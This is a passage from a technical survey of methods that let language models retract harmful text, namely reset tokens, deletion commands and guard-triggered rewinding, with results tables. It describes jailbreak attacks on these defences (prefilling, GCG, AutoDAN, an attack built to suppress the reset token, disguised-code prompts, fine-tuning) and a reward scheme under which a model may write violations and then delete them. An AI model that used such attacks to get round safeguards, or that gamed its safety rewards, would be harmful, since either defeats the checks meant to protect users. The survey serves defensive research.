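The probability of the reset token works as a safety score that the model updates with every token it writes. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe resetting as classification at every step. To get a complete harmful response, an attacker has to prevent a reset at every token, not just at the beginning.

If a model has a 1% chance of resetting at each token of a 200-token harmful response, the chance that it finishes without a reset is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. False alarms accumulate in the same way. At 0.1% per token, a safe 500-token response would trigger a reset about 39% of the time. These figures assume that the model samples each token and that the reset probability is constant. If the model instead always chooses the most probable token, it resets only where [RESET] is that token.

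The software could also read the token's probability instead of waiting for the token to appear. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) do this in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, using a token that marks harmful text but does not restart the response. They train the model to give the token a higher probability as soon as harm appears, while otherwise changing its output as little as possible. The software raises an alarm when the probability passes 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model. In tests on three models, this stopped nearly all attacks that supplied a compliant opening or sampled up to 16 responses. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harm.

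### Attacks, including one on the token itself

Zhang and colleagues tested the reset models against attackers who have a copy of the weights but must obtain the harmful response through the developer's service. This situation could realistically arise when a company publishes a model and also sells access to it. The service removes reset tokens from prompts and does not let users change the token's probability. They did not test attackers who retrain the model.

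The researchers used four attacks. Prefilling supplies the first words of a compliant response. GCG, also used in the tests of RAIN, adds an optimised string to the request. AutoDAN starts from prompts that people wrote to get around safety training and has a language model vary them, so its attacks read like normal text. The fourth, an adaptive attack, extends GCG to search for a string that makes the harmful response likely and the reset token unlikely throughout that response. It uses about four times as much computation as GCG's default. Because GCG and AutoDAN take a lot of computation, the researchers tested them on a random sample of 200 requests.

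Each cell gives the attack success rate without resets, then with them, and in brackets how often the reset model reset.

| Attack | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4% → 11.6% (92.7%) | 85.0% → 2.6% (98.9%) |
| GCG | 77.0% → 32.0% (53.0%) | 62.5% → 16.5% (69.0%) |
| Adaptive | 82.0% → 27.5% (34.5%) | 73.0% → 21.0% (36.5%) |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% → 60.0% (23.5%) | 84.0% → 37.0% (84.5%) |

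Resets lowered the success rate of every attack, almost to zero for prefilling attacks on Llama. The models were best prepared for prefilling because their training examples resemble it.

Under the adaptive attack, Llama reset about half as often as under GCG, but the attack's success rate rose only from 16.5% to 21.0%. In at least 42.5% of cases, the model neither reset nor gave a harmful response. Apparently, strings that kept the token unlikely were often bad at producing harmful text. Against Gemma, the adaptive attack did slightly worse than ordinary GCG, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

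AutoDAN was the most successful attack on the reset models, although it wasn't designed to target the token. Gemma usually failed to reset under this attack. Llama reset 84.5% of the time, but the attack still succeeded 37% of the time. These figures add up to 121.5%, so Llama must have reset and then written a harmful response anyway in at least 21.5% of cases. A reset removes the model's draft, but the attacker's prompt stays in the context and can mislead the model again.

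This is a serious exception to the finding that text after a reset is almost always safe. To address it, the researchers suggest returning a fixed refusal whenever the model resets, which would have capped AutoDAN's success rate against Llama at 15.5%. But every false alarm would also produce the fixed refusal, even if the model's second attempt would have been helpful.

Zhang and colleagues think AutoDAN worked so well because its long prompts were unlike anything in the training data. They conclude that none of their models is adequately robust against attacks and suggest training on attack prompts as a next step.

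### Tests by other researchers

The later evidence is mixed. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the reset token with ordinary reinforcement learning and their own method, RECAP, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that reasons at length before answering. During training, RECAP starts the model's reasoning with a flawed passage from another model and rewards the model if it still reaches a good answer. It uses no special token. Two of the paper's researchers had also worked on the reset token.

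| Test | Reinforcement learning | Reset token | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, safe responses | 96.8% | 84.4% | 99.7% |
| The same, after harmful reasoning from another model | 79.2% | 67.5% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak attacks, safe responses | 72.9% | 74.0% | 88.8% |
| Fortress attacks, safe responses | 68.9% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| XSTest, helpfulness on harmless requests | 78.0% | 75.0% | 91.9% |

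The reset token did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on disguised requests but worse on direct ones. The result in the second row is the most surprising, because the token is meant to help a model recover from a harmful opening. One possible reason is that the original training used short unsafe responses, whereas harmful reasoning can run for hundreds of words before it reaches an answer. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the token from that of the training method, because the reset token is normally trained with DPO rather than reinforcement learning. Nobody has reported training the same token with reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning.

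XSTest consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, a kind of request Zhang and colleagues had not tested. The reset model was slightly less helpful on these than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

*MetaDefense* (2025) tests a threat that the original tests left out, in which an attacker fine-tunes the model after the developer has finished its safety training. The attacker trains Qwen2.5 3B on news articles, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. Direct harmful requests then succeeded 13.7% of the time against the reset model, compared with 20.7% after plain safety fine-tuning. But the reset token gave no advantage when prompts asked for a compliant opening or forbade refusals, and role-playing prompts succeeded 63.5% of the time, twice as often as with plain safety fine-tuning. A rival method in the same paper has the model check whether the request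 or the unfinished response is harmful, and stops the response if so. It kept the success rate between 0% and 13.3% on all four kinds of prompt.

Reset models may also have trouble with harm that begins in the middle of a response. When Sel and colleagues supplied responses that began well and then turned harmful, a reset method lowered the attack success rate for Gemma 2 9B only from 52% to 45%. This evidence is indirect because they based this comparison on another group's training recipe rather than Zhang and colleagues'.

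The token-suppressing attack has been tested once more, in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), which adapted it for use against newer models that can delete only part of a response. It succeeded as often as ordinary GCG, 4.7% of the time on one set of requests and 4.3% on another. Such tokens may be hard to suppress, or this attack may be weak. The researchers did not try AutoDAN, which had been the stronger test of the original reset models.

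### Training on the model's own mistakes

The weak results on unfamiliar prompts fit a criticism in *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a fixed set of unsafe openings covers only a small part of what can go wrong and differs from the model's own mistakes, which change during training.

*Self-ReSET* collects new openings throughout training. A classifier reads the model's reasoning token by token. If it labels two tokens in a row unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe label and stores the text before it, along with the token that triggered the cut. The model later continues from that point and receives a reward only if its final answer is safe. It is also rewarded for answering harmless requests, which discourages it from refusing everything. The paper reports better resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but its method teaches the model to correct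 itself in its reasoning and does not delete the unsafe text. The same collection method could be used to train a reset token.

Even with more varied training, resetting would still depend on the model's ability to tell a bad draft from a good one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that resetting could in principle correct other kinds of error, but they expect invented facts and faulty reasoning to be harder to recognise than unsafe text. A harmful response is often recognisable after a sentence or two, while a false date or a wrong step in a proof can look exactly like a correct one.

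## Deleting only the faulty passage

A reset discards the whole draft, even if the fault is small. Other researchers have trained models to delete only part of it. Their first command removed a single token, and a recent one lets the model specify how many to remove.

### One token at a time

In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) gave Llama 2 7B a backspace token. The idea came from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn by copying an expert. A program that copies good drivers has few examples of steering back onto the road, because good drivers rarely leave it. After one small mistake, it is in a situation its training didn't cover, and its mistakes get worse. Language models have a similar problem because ordinary training teaches them to continue only real text, but in use they must continue text they generated themselves.

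SequenceMatch therefore trains on the model's own writing as well. For each pair of a prefix and a next action, let d be how often the pair occurs in real text and m how often it occurs when the model writes. In simplified form, training minimises

Σ (d − m)² / (d + m)

If a pair never occurs in real text, d is 0 and its term is m, so the loss rises each time the model produces it. Ordinary training has no term for such prefixes. But a better loss helps little once the model has drawn a token that nothing sensible can follow, so Cundy and Ermon added the backspace. To show the model how to use it, they occasionally inserted a random token into real text, followed by a backspace. When the model backspaces, the software also rolls back the key-value cache, which returns the model to its state before the deleted token.

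The researchers tested SequenceMatch on addition and subtraction in different number bases, with 5,000 training questions. Models trained with it answered 85% to 90% of the test questions correctly and did better than models trained the ordinary way. The new loss helped only a little without backspace examples, and examples with random tokens didn't help without the new loss, so the gain seems to have needed both. When the researchers planted wrong digits at the start of four answers, the model deleted them every time. They count three of its four final answers as correct, but only two of the answers printed in the paper are.

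On general text, SequenceMatch scored 0.91 on MAUVE, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely a model's writing resembles human writing. Ordinary training scored 0.85, or 0.84 with backspace examples added. However, with texts of 1,024 tokens, each SequenceMatch training step took about five times as long as usual.

Random tokens are easy mistakes to recognise, but the model missed one in a test passage about an election. The researchers had added the random word "operations" after "A recount is not automatic," and the model kept the word and attributed the sentence to an operations manager. Diab (2026), in *Reviser*, found the same weakness in small models that write with a movable cursor and can insert or delete at any point. These models rarely caught a wrong word that was plausible, although they deleted a token they had just repeated by mistake with a probability of 0.85 to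 0.87, and a correct token with a probability of only 0.01 to 0.04.

Harmful sentences are usually fluent, so a model may write dozens of tokens before it recognises the harm, and it would then need dozens of backspaces to delete them. Cundy and Ermon had already pointed out that a command to delete several tokens at once would take no more computation than a single backspace.

### Copying out the passage and replacing it

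BSAFE, the first of two systems by Sel and colleagues, corrects a whole passage at a time. After writing something harmful, the model produces a backtrack marker and copies the harmful passage to mark it for removal. It then produces a replace marker, writes a safe version and continues with the answer.

Each marker names the relevant safety policy, such as the one on racism or sexism, and an operator can raise or lower the probability of any marker without retraining the model. A medical researcher, for example, could switch off the rule against giving medical information and leave the others on.

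In the main test, models had to continue 100 responses that began helpfully and then turned toxic. Ordinary instruction-tuned models continued harmfully in 52% to 69% of cases, compared with 6% to 9% for BSAFE. On Gemma 2 9B, BSAFE lowered the rate to 9%, while a reset method lowered it only to 45%.

BSAFE's training data was a weakness. Gemma 2 27B generated 128,000 questions and answers, along with harmful sentences and their corrections. The BSAFE paper reports no loss of ability on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, but its training data included practice problems from both. In their later paper, Sel and colleagues compared a model trained on this kind of data with an ordinary instruction-tuned model on general chat. Gemini 2.0, used as the judge, rated the ordinary model better 71.8% of the time.

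The markers can also help protect a model during later fine-tuning, which can undo its safety training. Wherever the original model gives the markers a combined probability above 1%, the method trains the new model to keep the original's probabilities for them. Elsewhere, the new model learns from the new data as usual. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, attacks that supplied the start of a harmful answer succeeded 7.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 80.3% under an earlier method that protects only the first few tokens of a response. This helps a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune without the protection.

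### Deleting by number

RLBF (reinforcement learning with backtracking feedback) is the successor to BSAFE. The model produces one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete, instead of copying out the faulty passage as it did in BSAFE. Sel and colleagues published RLBF at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

Suppose a model is writing a 600-token answer about leadership. After 400 good tokens, it writes a sexist 20-token sentence and immediately detects the problem. It still has to write a 20-token replacement and the remaining 180 tokens.

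| Command | Tokens written beyond the final 600 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 400 good, 20 bad, 1 marker | 1,021 |
| Single backspaces | 20 bad, 20 backspaces | 640 |
| BSAFE | 20 bad, 20 copied, 2 markers | 642 |
| RLBF | 20 bad, 2 markers | 622 |

Nearly all the saving comes from keeping the 400 good tokens, which all three partial methods do. If the bad sentence had come first, a reset would have used 21 extra tokens, one fewer than RLBF. With RLBF, the model can also get the same effect as a reset by giving the length of the whole draft as the number of tokens to delete.

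In tests, RLBF used an average of 79.1 fewer tokens per corrected response than BSAFE's format would have needed for the same corrections. Both formats use two markers, so the difference should equal the length of the deleted text, which BSAFE's format copies. That text must therefore have averaged about 79 tokens, or several sentences. Sel and colleagues estimate that using fewer tokens saves roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds per correction on a hosted model.

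### Only the reader's copy changes

In RLBF, the key-value cache still holds the harmful passage and the command to delete it, and the model continues from there instead of returning to its earlier state. A separate program, the output handler, removes the passage from the text the user receives. RLBF's deletion is therefore a retraction, like the reset token.

Sel and colleagues say the handler needs only a small buffer. But the handler must hold back at least 79 tokens to hide a deletion of that length, which would delay the text by about three seconds at the speeds their estimate implies.

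The harmful passage also remains in the model's raw output, so anyone who runs a copy of the model can read it by leaving out the handler. This matters little for a service that keeps its weights private, but it limits what RLBF could do for a model with public weights.

### Planting violations in good answers

To avoid BSAFE's loss of quality, the researchers changed how they made the training data and called the new method BSAFE+. They start with good answers to real chat questions, written by the model to be trained. They cut each answer at a random point and prompt a language model to continue it with something harmful. The prompt specifies a subtle violation that fits the surrounding text, without phrases such as "let's be honest" that would give it away.

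Since the original answer is safe and complete, the software knows exactly how many tokens to delete and how the answer should continue. The continuation is also in the model's own style. Training teaches the model to produce the deletion command after the violation and then resume the original answer. (The formula in the paper leaves the violation out of the model's input. This must be a slip, because a model trained that way would learn to delete good text.)

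The model trained on this data won 49.4% of comparisons judged by Gemini 2.0, and the ordinary model won 50.6%, so the quality problem practically disappeared. The recipe produced 300,000 examples, and fine-tuning on them took about 250 of the 800 GPU hours that each RLBF model needed.

### What the rewards encourage

The other 550 hours went to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and a critic, another language model, checks them for violations. Training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The critic is used only during training. Afterward, the model itself determines when to delete, unlike systems in which an outside checker triggers the rollback.

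| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe response without deleting anything | +1 |
| Writes a violation and leaves it in | −1 |
| Deletes text that contained no violation | −0.5 |
| Deletes a violation and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deletes a violation, but the rest is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |

A response in which the model successfully deletes a violation gets the same reward as one that was safe throughout. The model therefore has little reason to avoid violations it can reliably delete. Suppose it always tries to delete them and succeeds 95% of the time. Writing a violation then earns an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.2) = 0.94, only 0.06 less than writing a clean response. This difference shrinks toward zero as the model gets better at deleting. A slightly lower reward for successful deletions would preserve the incentive to write safely from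 the start.

The penalties also favour deletion in doubtful cases. If the critic would flag a passage with probability p, and deletion always works, then the average reward is p − 0.5(1 − p) for deleting the passage and (1 − p) − p for keeping it. Deleting is better once p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. This seems reasonable for general chat, where a needless deletion usually does less harm than a missed violation.

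The −0.2 is harder to justify. A model that deletes one harmful passage and then writes another loses only 0.2, while a model that leaves the first passage in place loses 1, even though the user receives harmful text in both cases.

### Results on harmful text

Sel and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. They compared RLBF with fine-tuning on the BSAFE+ data alone, reinforcement learning that gave no rewards for deletion, and Circuit Breakers, which changes a model's internal activations to interrupt it when it is about to write something harmful. The first two rows of the table give the range of attack success rates across the five models.

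| Test | Instruction-tuned | Reinforcement learning without deletion | Circuit Breakers | BSAFE+ | RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 24–28% | 22–25% | 17–21% | 14–17% | 1–2% |
| Harmful text inserted mid-response | 68–81% | 61–72% | 13–18% | 3–6% | 3–7% |
| GCG (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 62.6% | 10.7% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Altered sampling settings (HEx-PHI requests) | 54.9% | 51.7% | 12.4% | 5.0% | 3.7% |

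Both deletion methods did better than Circuit Breakers on every test in the table. According to Sel and colleagues, Circuit Breakers also produces incoherent text when it interrupts a response, whereas a model that deletes text can still finish its answer.

Fine-tuning alone was enough to deal with text that an attacker inserted mid-response, and reinforcement learning brought no further improvement. Fine-tuning had prepared the models best for this test because the inserted text closely resembles the planted violations in the training data. On harmful requests, where the models had to correct their own violations, reinforcement learning cut the attack success rate from about 15% to 1% or 2%. Similarly, with the reset token, fine-tuned Llama often abandoned unsafe openings that someone else had written but hardly ever its own. A model can apparently learn to correct planted text from examples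 of deletion, but it also needs practice on its own mistakes to learn to correct those.

The new command format probably contributed less than this practice. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the same data in BSAFE's copy-and-replace format, 17% to 22% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 14% to 17% for deletion by number.

### Does the model avoid harm or take it back?

Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also makes the model less likely to write violations in the first place. They tested the importance of deletion by preventing a trained model from producing the deletion tokens. These are the success rates for harmful requests:

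| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 22% |
| RLBF with deletion blocked | 18% |
| RLBF with deletion blocked only mid-response | 7% |
| RLBF | 1% |

With deletion blocked, RLBF was still 6 points safer than the instruction-tuned model. Deletion accounts for the other 17 points. The model apparently still begins harmful answers nearly as often as before and then retracts them, which is expected because its rewards treat a retracted violation like a clean answer. The 18% may overstate how often it begins harmful answers, because blocking a token the model has learned to rely on can lead to unusual continuations.

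When the researchers blocked only deletions in the middle of the response, 11 of the 17 points remained. Most of the benefit on harmful requests therefore came from deletions elsewhere, presumably near the beginning, where a full reset would discard little more text. Partial deletion should matter more for ordinary requests, when one bad sentence appears in a long, otherwise useful answer.

### Ordinary requests

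RLBF had almost no effect on general ability. On each of four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B trained with RLBF scored within 0.3 percentage points of the instruction-tuned models. But these benchmarks seldom touch on sensitive subjects, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would needlessly delete parts of, for example, an answer about medication.

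Needless deletions could be a problem because the critic uses a broad standard for violations. Its instructions include examples of passages to correct, such as a sentence that calls a good leader "a man", one that refers to a registered nurse as "she", and advice to throw old batteries in the regular trash. For faults this small, deleting a few words is more sensible than discarding the whole answer. However, a model that applies the same standard to a history essay or a novel might delete a lot of legitimate text.

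The researchers checked the critic on 100 responses they had written or assembled by hand, and it was right about 98% of the time. They rated 43 violations as high severity, 38 as medium and 19 as low. Since these total 100, every response apparently contained a violation, so the test could not measure how often the critic flags harmless text. A weaker critic, with 82% accuracy on the same responses, still produced models that answered only 2% to 4% of harmful requests. RLBF therefore doesn't seem to need a nearly perfect critic to reduce harm. These results don't show whether a critic with many false alarms would train the model to delete too much.

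### Who judged the answers, and who attacked the command

In the BSAFE tests, Gemini 2.0 decided whether each attack had succeeded. Its instructions were to count any harmful information as a success, even if the model then refused to continue. The RLBF paper names Gemini 2.0 as the judge of chat quality but names no judge of attack success. If the critic that gave the rewards also graded the final tests, the model may have learned to satisfy that particular critic, much as the reset models may have learned the preferences of Llama Guard 2.

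The researchers also trained each model only once, so differences of a point or two, such as those between BSAFE+ and RLBF on inserted text, may be due to chance.

One attack, the token-suppressing version of GCG from Zhang and colleagues, did target the deletion command. It did no better than ordinary GCG against RLBF, and it changed the success rate against BSAFE+ by at most 0.4 points.

Even when an attacker does not suppress the command, a numbered deletion can fail if the model gives the wrong number. If the number is too small, the handler leaves part of the harmful passage in the answer, and if it is too large, the handler removes good text. An attacker could search for a prompt that makes the model delete 5 tokens when it should delete 50. Sel and colleagues did not test this attack. They also did not test prompts that lead the model to write a second harmful passage after deleting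 the first, although AutoDAN had often had this effect on the reset version of Llama.

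## Safety checks that send the model back to the last safe point

The reset token and RLBF's deletion command work only after extensive training. A service can instead leave the model unchanged and use software to pause generation at intervals, check the draft, and return to the last point that passed. The model can check the draft itself, or the service can run a separate guard model, a classifier that recognises harmful text.

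### A question after every 32 tokens

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) introduces Progressive Self-Reflection, a method in which the model checks its own draft. After every 32 tokens, the software pauses generation and gives the model a temporary prompt: "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful." The prompt then repeats the draft and ends just before the verdict. The software compares the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the software removes the prompt and the model continues. Otherwise, the software returns to the latest checkpoint that passed. For example, if a draft passes at token 64 and fails at token 96, the software deletes the last 32 tokens. RAIN also uses a frozen model to evaluate its own text, but it searches ahead before committing to any text.

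After going back, the model either samples again or gives a safe fallback answer. The experiments used greedy decoding, which would only repeat the rejected text, so much of the improvement probably comes from the fallback.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One check covers only the first 32 tokens, and eight checks cover the first 256.

| Attack | No checks | 1 check | 8 checks | Checks to the end |
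|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening supplied (HEx-PHI) | 77.5% | 11.1% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| AutoDAN | 72.9% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 73.9% | 33.8% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepInception | 86.6% | 67.6% | 32.7% | 29.1% |
| Language games | 88.6% | 85.2% | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| CodeChameleon | 96.4% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 60.5% |

A single early check stops most attacks whose harm is immediately obvious. It does little against CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as an encrypted coding task, because the model often fails to recognise the harm in its own draft. On the larger Qwen2.5 14B, this attack succeeded 31% of the time even when checks continued to the end of the response. PromptGuard, a filter that reads only the user's prompt, stopped the attack every time.

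The checks barely changed Llama's performance on ordinary tasks. Its score rose from 79.8% to 80.7% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and from 60.8% to 61.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. As with RLBF, these benchmarks are weak evidence about how often the checks raise false alarms on sensitive requests.

To save time, Phan and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the number of checks. It uses the model's internal activations for the prompt and the first few tokens to predict how many checks it would take to detect harm, with zero for a harmless request. They tested safety with attacks that supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, and measured time on ordinary dialogue summaries. With Llama, attacks succeeded 8% of the time and the summaries took about 4,000 seconds in total when the network chose the number of checks, compared with 10% and 4,822 seconds for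 one fixed check. However, if the network misclassifies a harmful prompt as harmless, the response may get no checks.

### Waiting for the end of a claim

A check after a fixed number of tokens can fall in the middle of a sentence, so *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks after each claim, a stretch of text with a complete meaning. To find the end of a claim with little computation, the software looks for a point where a full stop or new line becomes probable enough. It also requires each claim to have a minimum length, to avoid splitting the text too finely.

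A guard model then gives the draft a score for "safe" and for each harmful category, such as violence. The software subtracts the highest harmful score from the safe score and returns to the last safe point if the difference is no greater than a threshold. With scores of 0.7 for "safe" and 0.2 for "violence", the difference is 0.5, so the software rejects the claim at a threshold of 0.6 and accepts it at 0.4. Kang and colleagues call the result a backtrack probability, but their formula gives only 0 or 1. They describe a threshold of 1 as strict enforcement, although under the formula the software would then reject every claim.

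After a rejection, the model returns to the previous claim boundary and samples again. The guard keeps its own key-value cache for the accepted claims, so it processes only the new claim. If the model makes too little progress, the software switches to "safe resampling", which adds noise to the model's cached vectors, or masks or shuffles some of them. This may disrupt an adversarial string, whose effect often depends on its exact tokens.

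Kang and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Llama 3.1, using harmful requests with GCG strings added. The method had the lowest average risk of the six tested, which included ordinary generation and best-of-10. It took about 7 seconds per request, or less than 5 with the guard's cache, while best-of-10 took more than 40. But the risk score comes from the same guard that triggers the rewinds, which favours this method. The experiments also didn't measure helpfulness, so a system that refused everything could have scored just as well.

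### What the certificate guarantees

C-SafeGen also provides a statistical certificate. The operator runs the system on a set of calibration prompts and averages the guard's risk scores, where the risk of a response is 1 minus its "safe" score. The certificate gives an upper limit on the true average risk. One way to calculate the limit r is to solve

N · [a · ln(a/r) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − r))] = ln(1/δ)

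for the solution above a, where N is the number of prompts, a is their average risk and δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong. A second calculation uses the binomial distribution, and the certificate takes the lower result. With 500 prompts, an average risk of 5% and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 7.5%. If all 500 responses had a risk of zero, it would still be 0.6%.

The proof covers only the average, although the theorem's notation suggests a limit for each response. The limit also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, which an attacker can prevent by inventing a new kind of prompt. Most importantly, a harmful response counts as zero risk if the guard rates it as perfectly safe. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the guard's quality and that new kinds of prompts may invalidate it.

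An operator could use the same calculation to certify ordinary generation, without rewinding. Rewinding only helps to lower the limit.

A second theorem lets the operator choose among several settings. To keep the total chance of a wrong certificate at 5% across ten settings, the operator can test each one at 0.5%. In experiments with a target risk of 10%, the risk stayed below the target in every tested setting, and stricter thresholds made it lower and steadier.

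A third theorem states that, without safe resampling, the method produces the model's own distribution restricted to responses the guard accepts. The proof assumes that one unsafe claim makes the whole response unsafe, but that assumption isn't enough to prove the theorem. Suppose a model starts with claim A or claim B, each with probability 1/2, and the guard accepts both. The second claim is safe 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. If the theorem held, 90% of two-claim responses (0.45/0.50) would start with A. But the algorithm keeps the first claim and redraws the second until it passes, so only 50% do.

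Redrawing until a claim passes raises the probability of every acceptable claim at that point, but by a different factor after A than after B. The proof doesn't account for this difference. VGB avoids the distortion by sometimes going back past text with nothing wrong with it. The mistake doesn't affect the two risk guarantees, but as a result C-SafeGen too often keeps openings that usually lead to harm.

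### How often to check

Suppose a model writes a 400-token answer with one harmful sentence. The next check detects it, the software returns to the previous checkpoint, and the model rewrites the text from there, which then passes. The table assumes that each check takes 36 milliseconds, as in *SentGuard*, and that the model writes 50 tokens a second and pauses during checks.

| | Every 20 tokens | Every 100 tokens |
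|---|---|---|
| Checks without a fault | 20 | 4 |
| Checks with one fault | 21 | 5 |
| Tokens discarded with one fault | 20 | 100 |
| Added time without a fault | 0.72 s | 0.14 s |
| Added time with one fault | 1.16 s | 2.18 s |

Checking every 20 tokens saves time on average only if more than 36% of answers contain a fault, which is unlikely in ordinary chat. But if the service hides its rewinds, the first words appear after 0.4 seconds with checks every 20 tokens, compared with 2 seconds with the longer interval.

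More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags safe text 1% of the time, independently of the others, 4 checks interrupt 4% of safe answers and 20 checks interrupt 18%.

Phan and colleagues tried checking at intervals from 1 to 256 tokens and found that 16 balanced safety and time well. *PGuard* (2026), a guard for models that handle images and text, checks every 10 tokens, on the grounds that risk usually develops over phrases and passages.

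This calculation assumes that the guard detects the harm at the first check after it begins. If the guard detects it one check later, the last checkpoint that passed already contains the start of the harmful passage, and the model continues from there.

### Judging text without its ending

A guard that checks unfinished text has to judge it before the rest is written. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that result. A guard may block an answer at "how to overdose" even if the rest would have explained how to prevent an overdose. It may also miss an attack that spreads harmful content across phrases that look harmless on their own.

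These errors are also common in other tests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses 332 pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which one becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. Before corrective training, the guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. In an intermediate version, many false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response, so the prompt apparently triggered them.

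Guards trained on complete responses can do especially badly on partial ones. On one of *SentGuard*'s test sets, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of safe responses at some point before they ended. SentGuard, which is also trained on partial responses, had an average false-alarm rate of 7.4% over five test sets. On one of those sets, training on partial responses raised the share of harmful responses detected within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

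Detection can also be fast. The guard in *Run One, Get Two* (2026) caught 83.6% of harmful responses with a median delay of five tokens when false alarms were limited to 5%. Some guards react too early. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares alarms with human markings on 300 responses and finds that two guards trained with token-by-token labels tend to fire before the harmful part begins. A rewinding system that acts on such an alarm discards harmless text, and the harmful passage may still lie ahead.

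FreoStream addresses this problem by predicting the rest of the answer. When a fast guard flags a token, a second version of the guard summarises the likely continuation and reasons about the whole answer. The software blocks the answer only if the second version also judges it unsafe. On responses from GPT-4o, this system wrongly blocked 7.2% of harmless answers, compared with 28.4% for the original guard. The attack success rate also fell, from 17.2% to 12.5%.

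Prediction reduced the share of harmless answers wrongly blocked, but not the share of attacks that succeeded. Without it, the system wrongly blocked 28.7% of harmless answers, and 12.0% of attacks succeeded, slightly fewer than with prediction. The second verdict can only cancel alarms, so it cannot stop attacks that the fast guard misses. The drop in attack success came from additional training of the fast guard. Wang and colleagues removed GPT-4o's plain refusals before the test, so the figures measure the guard rather than the safety of the whole service.

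### Blocking or trying again

FreoStream blocks an answer instead of rewinding it. If the safety check flags a good answer by mistake, the user loses the rest of it. Rewinding only uses some extra tokens and delays the answer, provided the next attempt passes the check.

On a harmful request, however, each rewind gives the model another chance to write something harmful that the guard misses. Suppose the guard catches 90% of harmful passages and the model never writes a safe one. Blocking without retries lets 10% through. With up to five retries, and if the guard's errors are independent, the chance that one of the six attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Real models sometimes write a safe replacement, which lowers this risk, but a retry should still change something besides the random draw.

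In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested software that hides the latest 40 tokens from the user while a guard checks the draft every 20 tokens. If the guard raises an alarm, the software deletes all 40 tokens and restores the earlier key-value cache, up to five times. On prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful responses 12.3% of the time without intervention and 10.1% with plain resampling.

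The rate dropped to 4.5% when the model criticised its rejected draft before continuing. This criticism begins with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized" and becomes part of the answer, so the user may read an apology for text that never appeared. Inserting the opening phrase without asking for criticism lowered the rate to 6.1%. With plain resampling, the model's responses won 58.3% of quality comparisons against GPT-4o, compared with 56.0% with self-criticism.

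Rewinding also limits the damage from stronger interventions such as contrastive decoding, which steers a model away from tokens that an unsafe model favours. When Hu and colleagues applied contrastive decoding at full strength to every token, 6.6% of responses were harmful and the model won almost no comparisons. Applying it only after an alarm reduced harmful responses to 4.6% and raised the win rate to 49.6%.

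Rewinding further reduced harmful responses more than adding retries did. With a small buffer, the rate of harmful responses levelled off at around 4.5% as retries increased, while larger buffers brought it down to about 1% for a similar wait. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper describes the settings for this test inconsistently. The pattern matches the bracket experiment, where longer rewinds got the model out of a bad opening.

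### Masking text again in diffusion models

A masked diffusion model goes back by hiding positions it has filled and filling them again. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) first measured whether harmful tokens disappear by themselves during generation. In successful attacks on the LLaDA model, 80% of risky tokens were still risky 32 steps after the model filled them in, and 72% after 96 steps.

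Lee and colleagues' system generates 128 tokens in blocks of 32. After the first block, a small classifier checks the model's activations. If it detects harm, the software masks the whole block and 80% of the prompt, and the model fills in the masked positions again. MDM-VGB masks individual positions rather than whole blocks. Throughout generation, Lee and colleagues also steer the model by adjusting its activations at masked positions, more strongly when the draft looks riskier.

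The table shows how often three attacks succeeded on requests from JailbreakBench. Prefix adds a long instruction to ignore all restrictions, PAP makes the request more persuasive, and DIJA puts harmful text around masked positions that the model then fills in.

| Attack | LLaDA 8B, no defence | LLaDA 8B, defended | Dream 7B, no defence | Dream 7B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 32.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
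| PAP | 6.2% | 4.2% | 19.8% | 15.8% |
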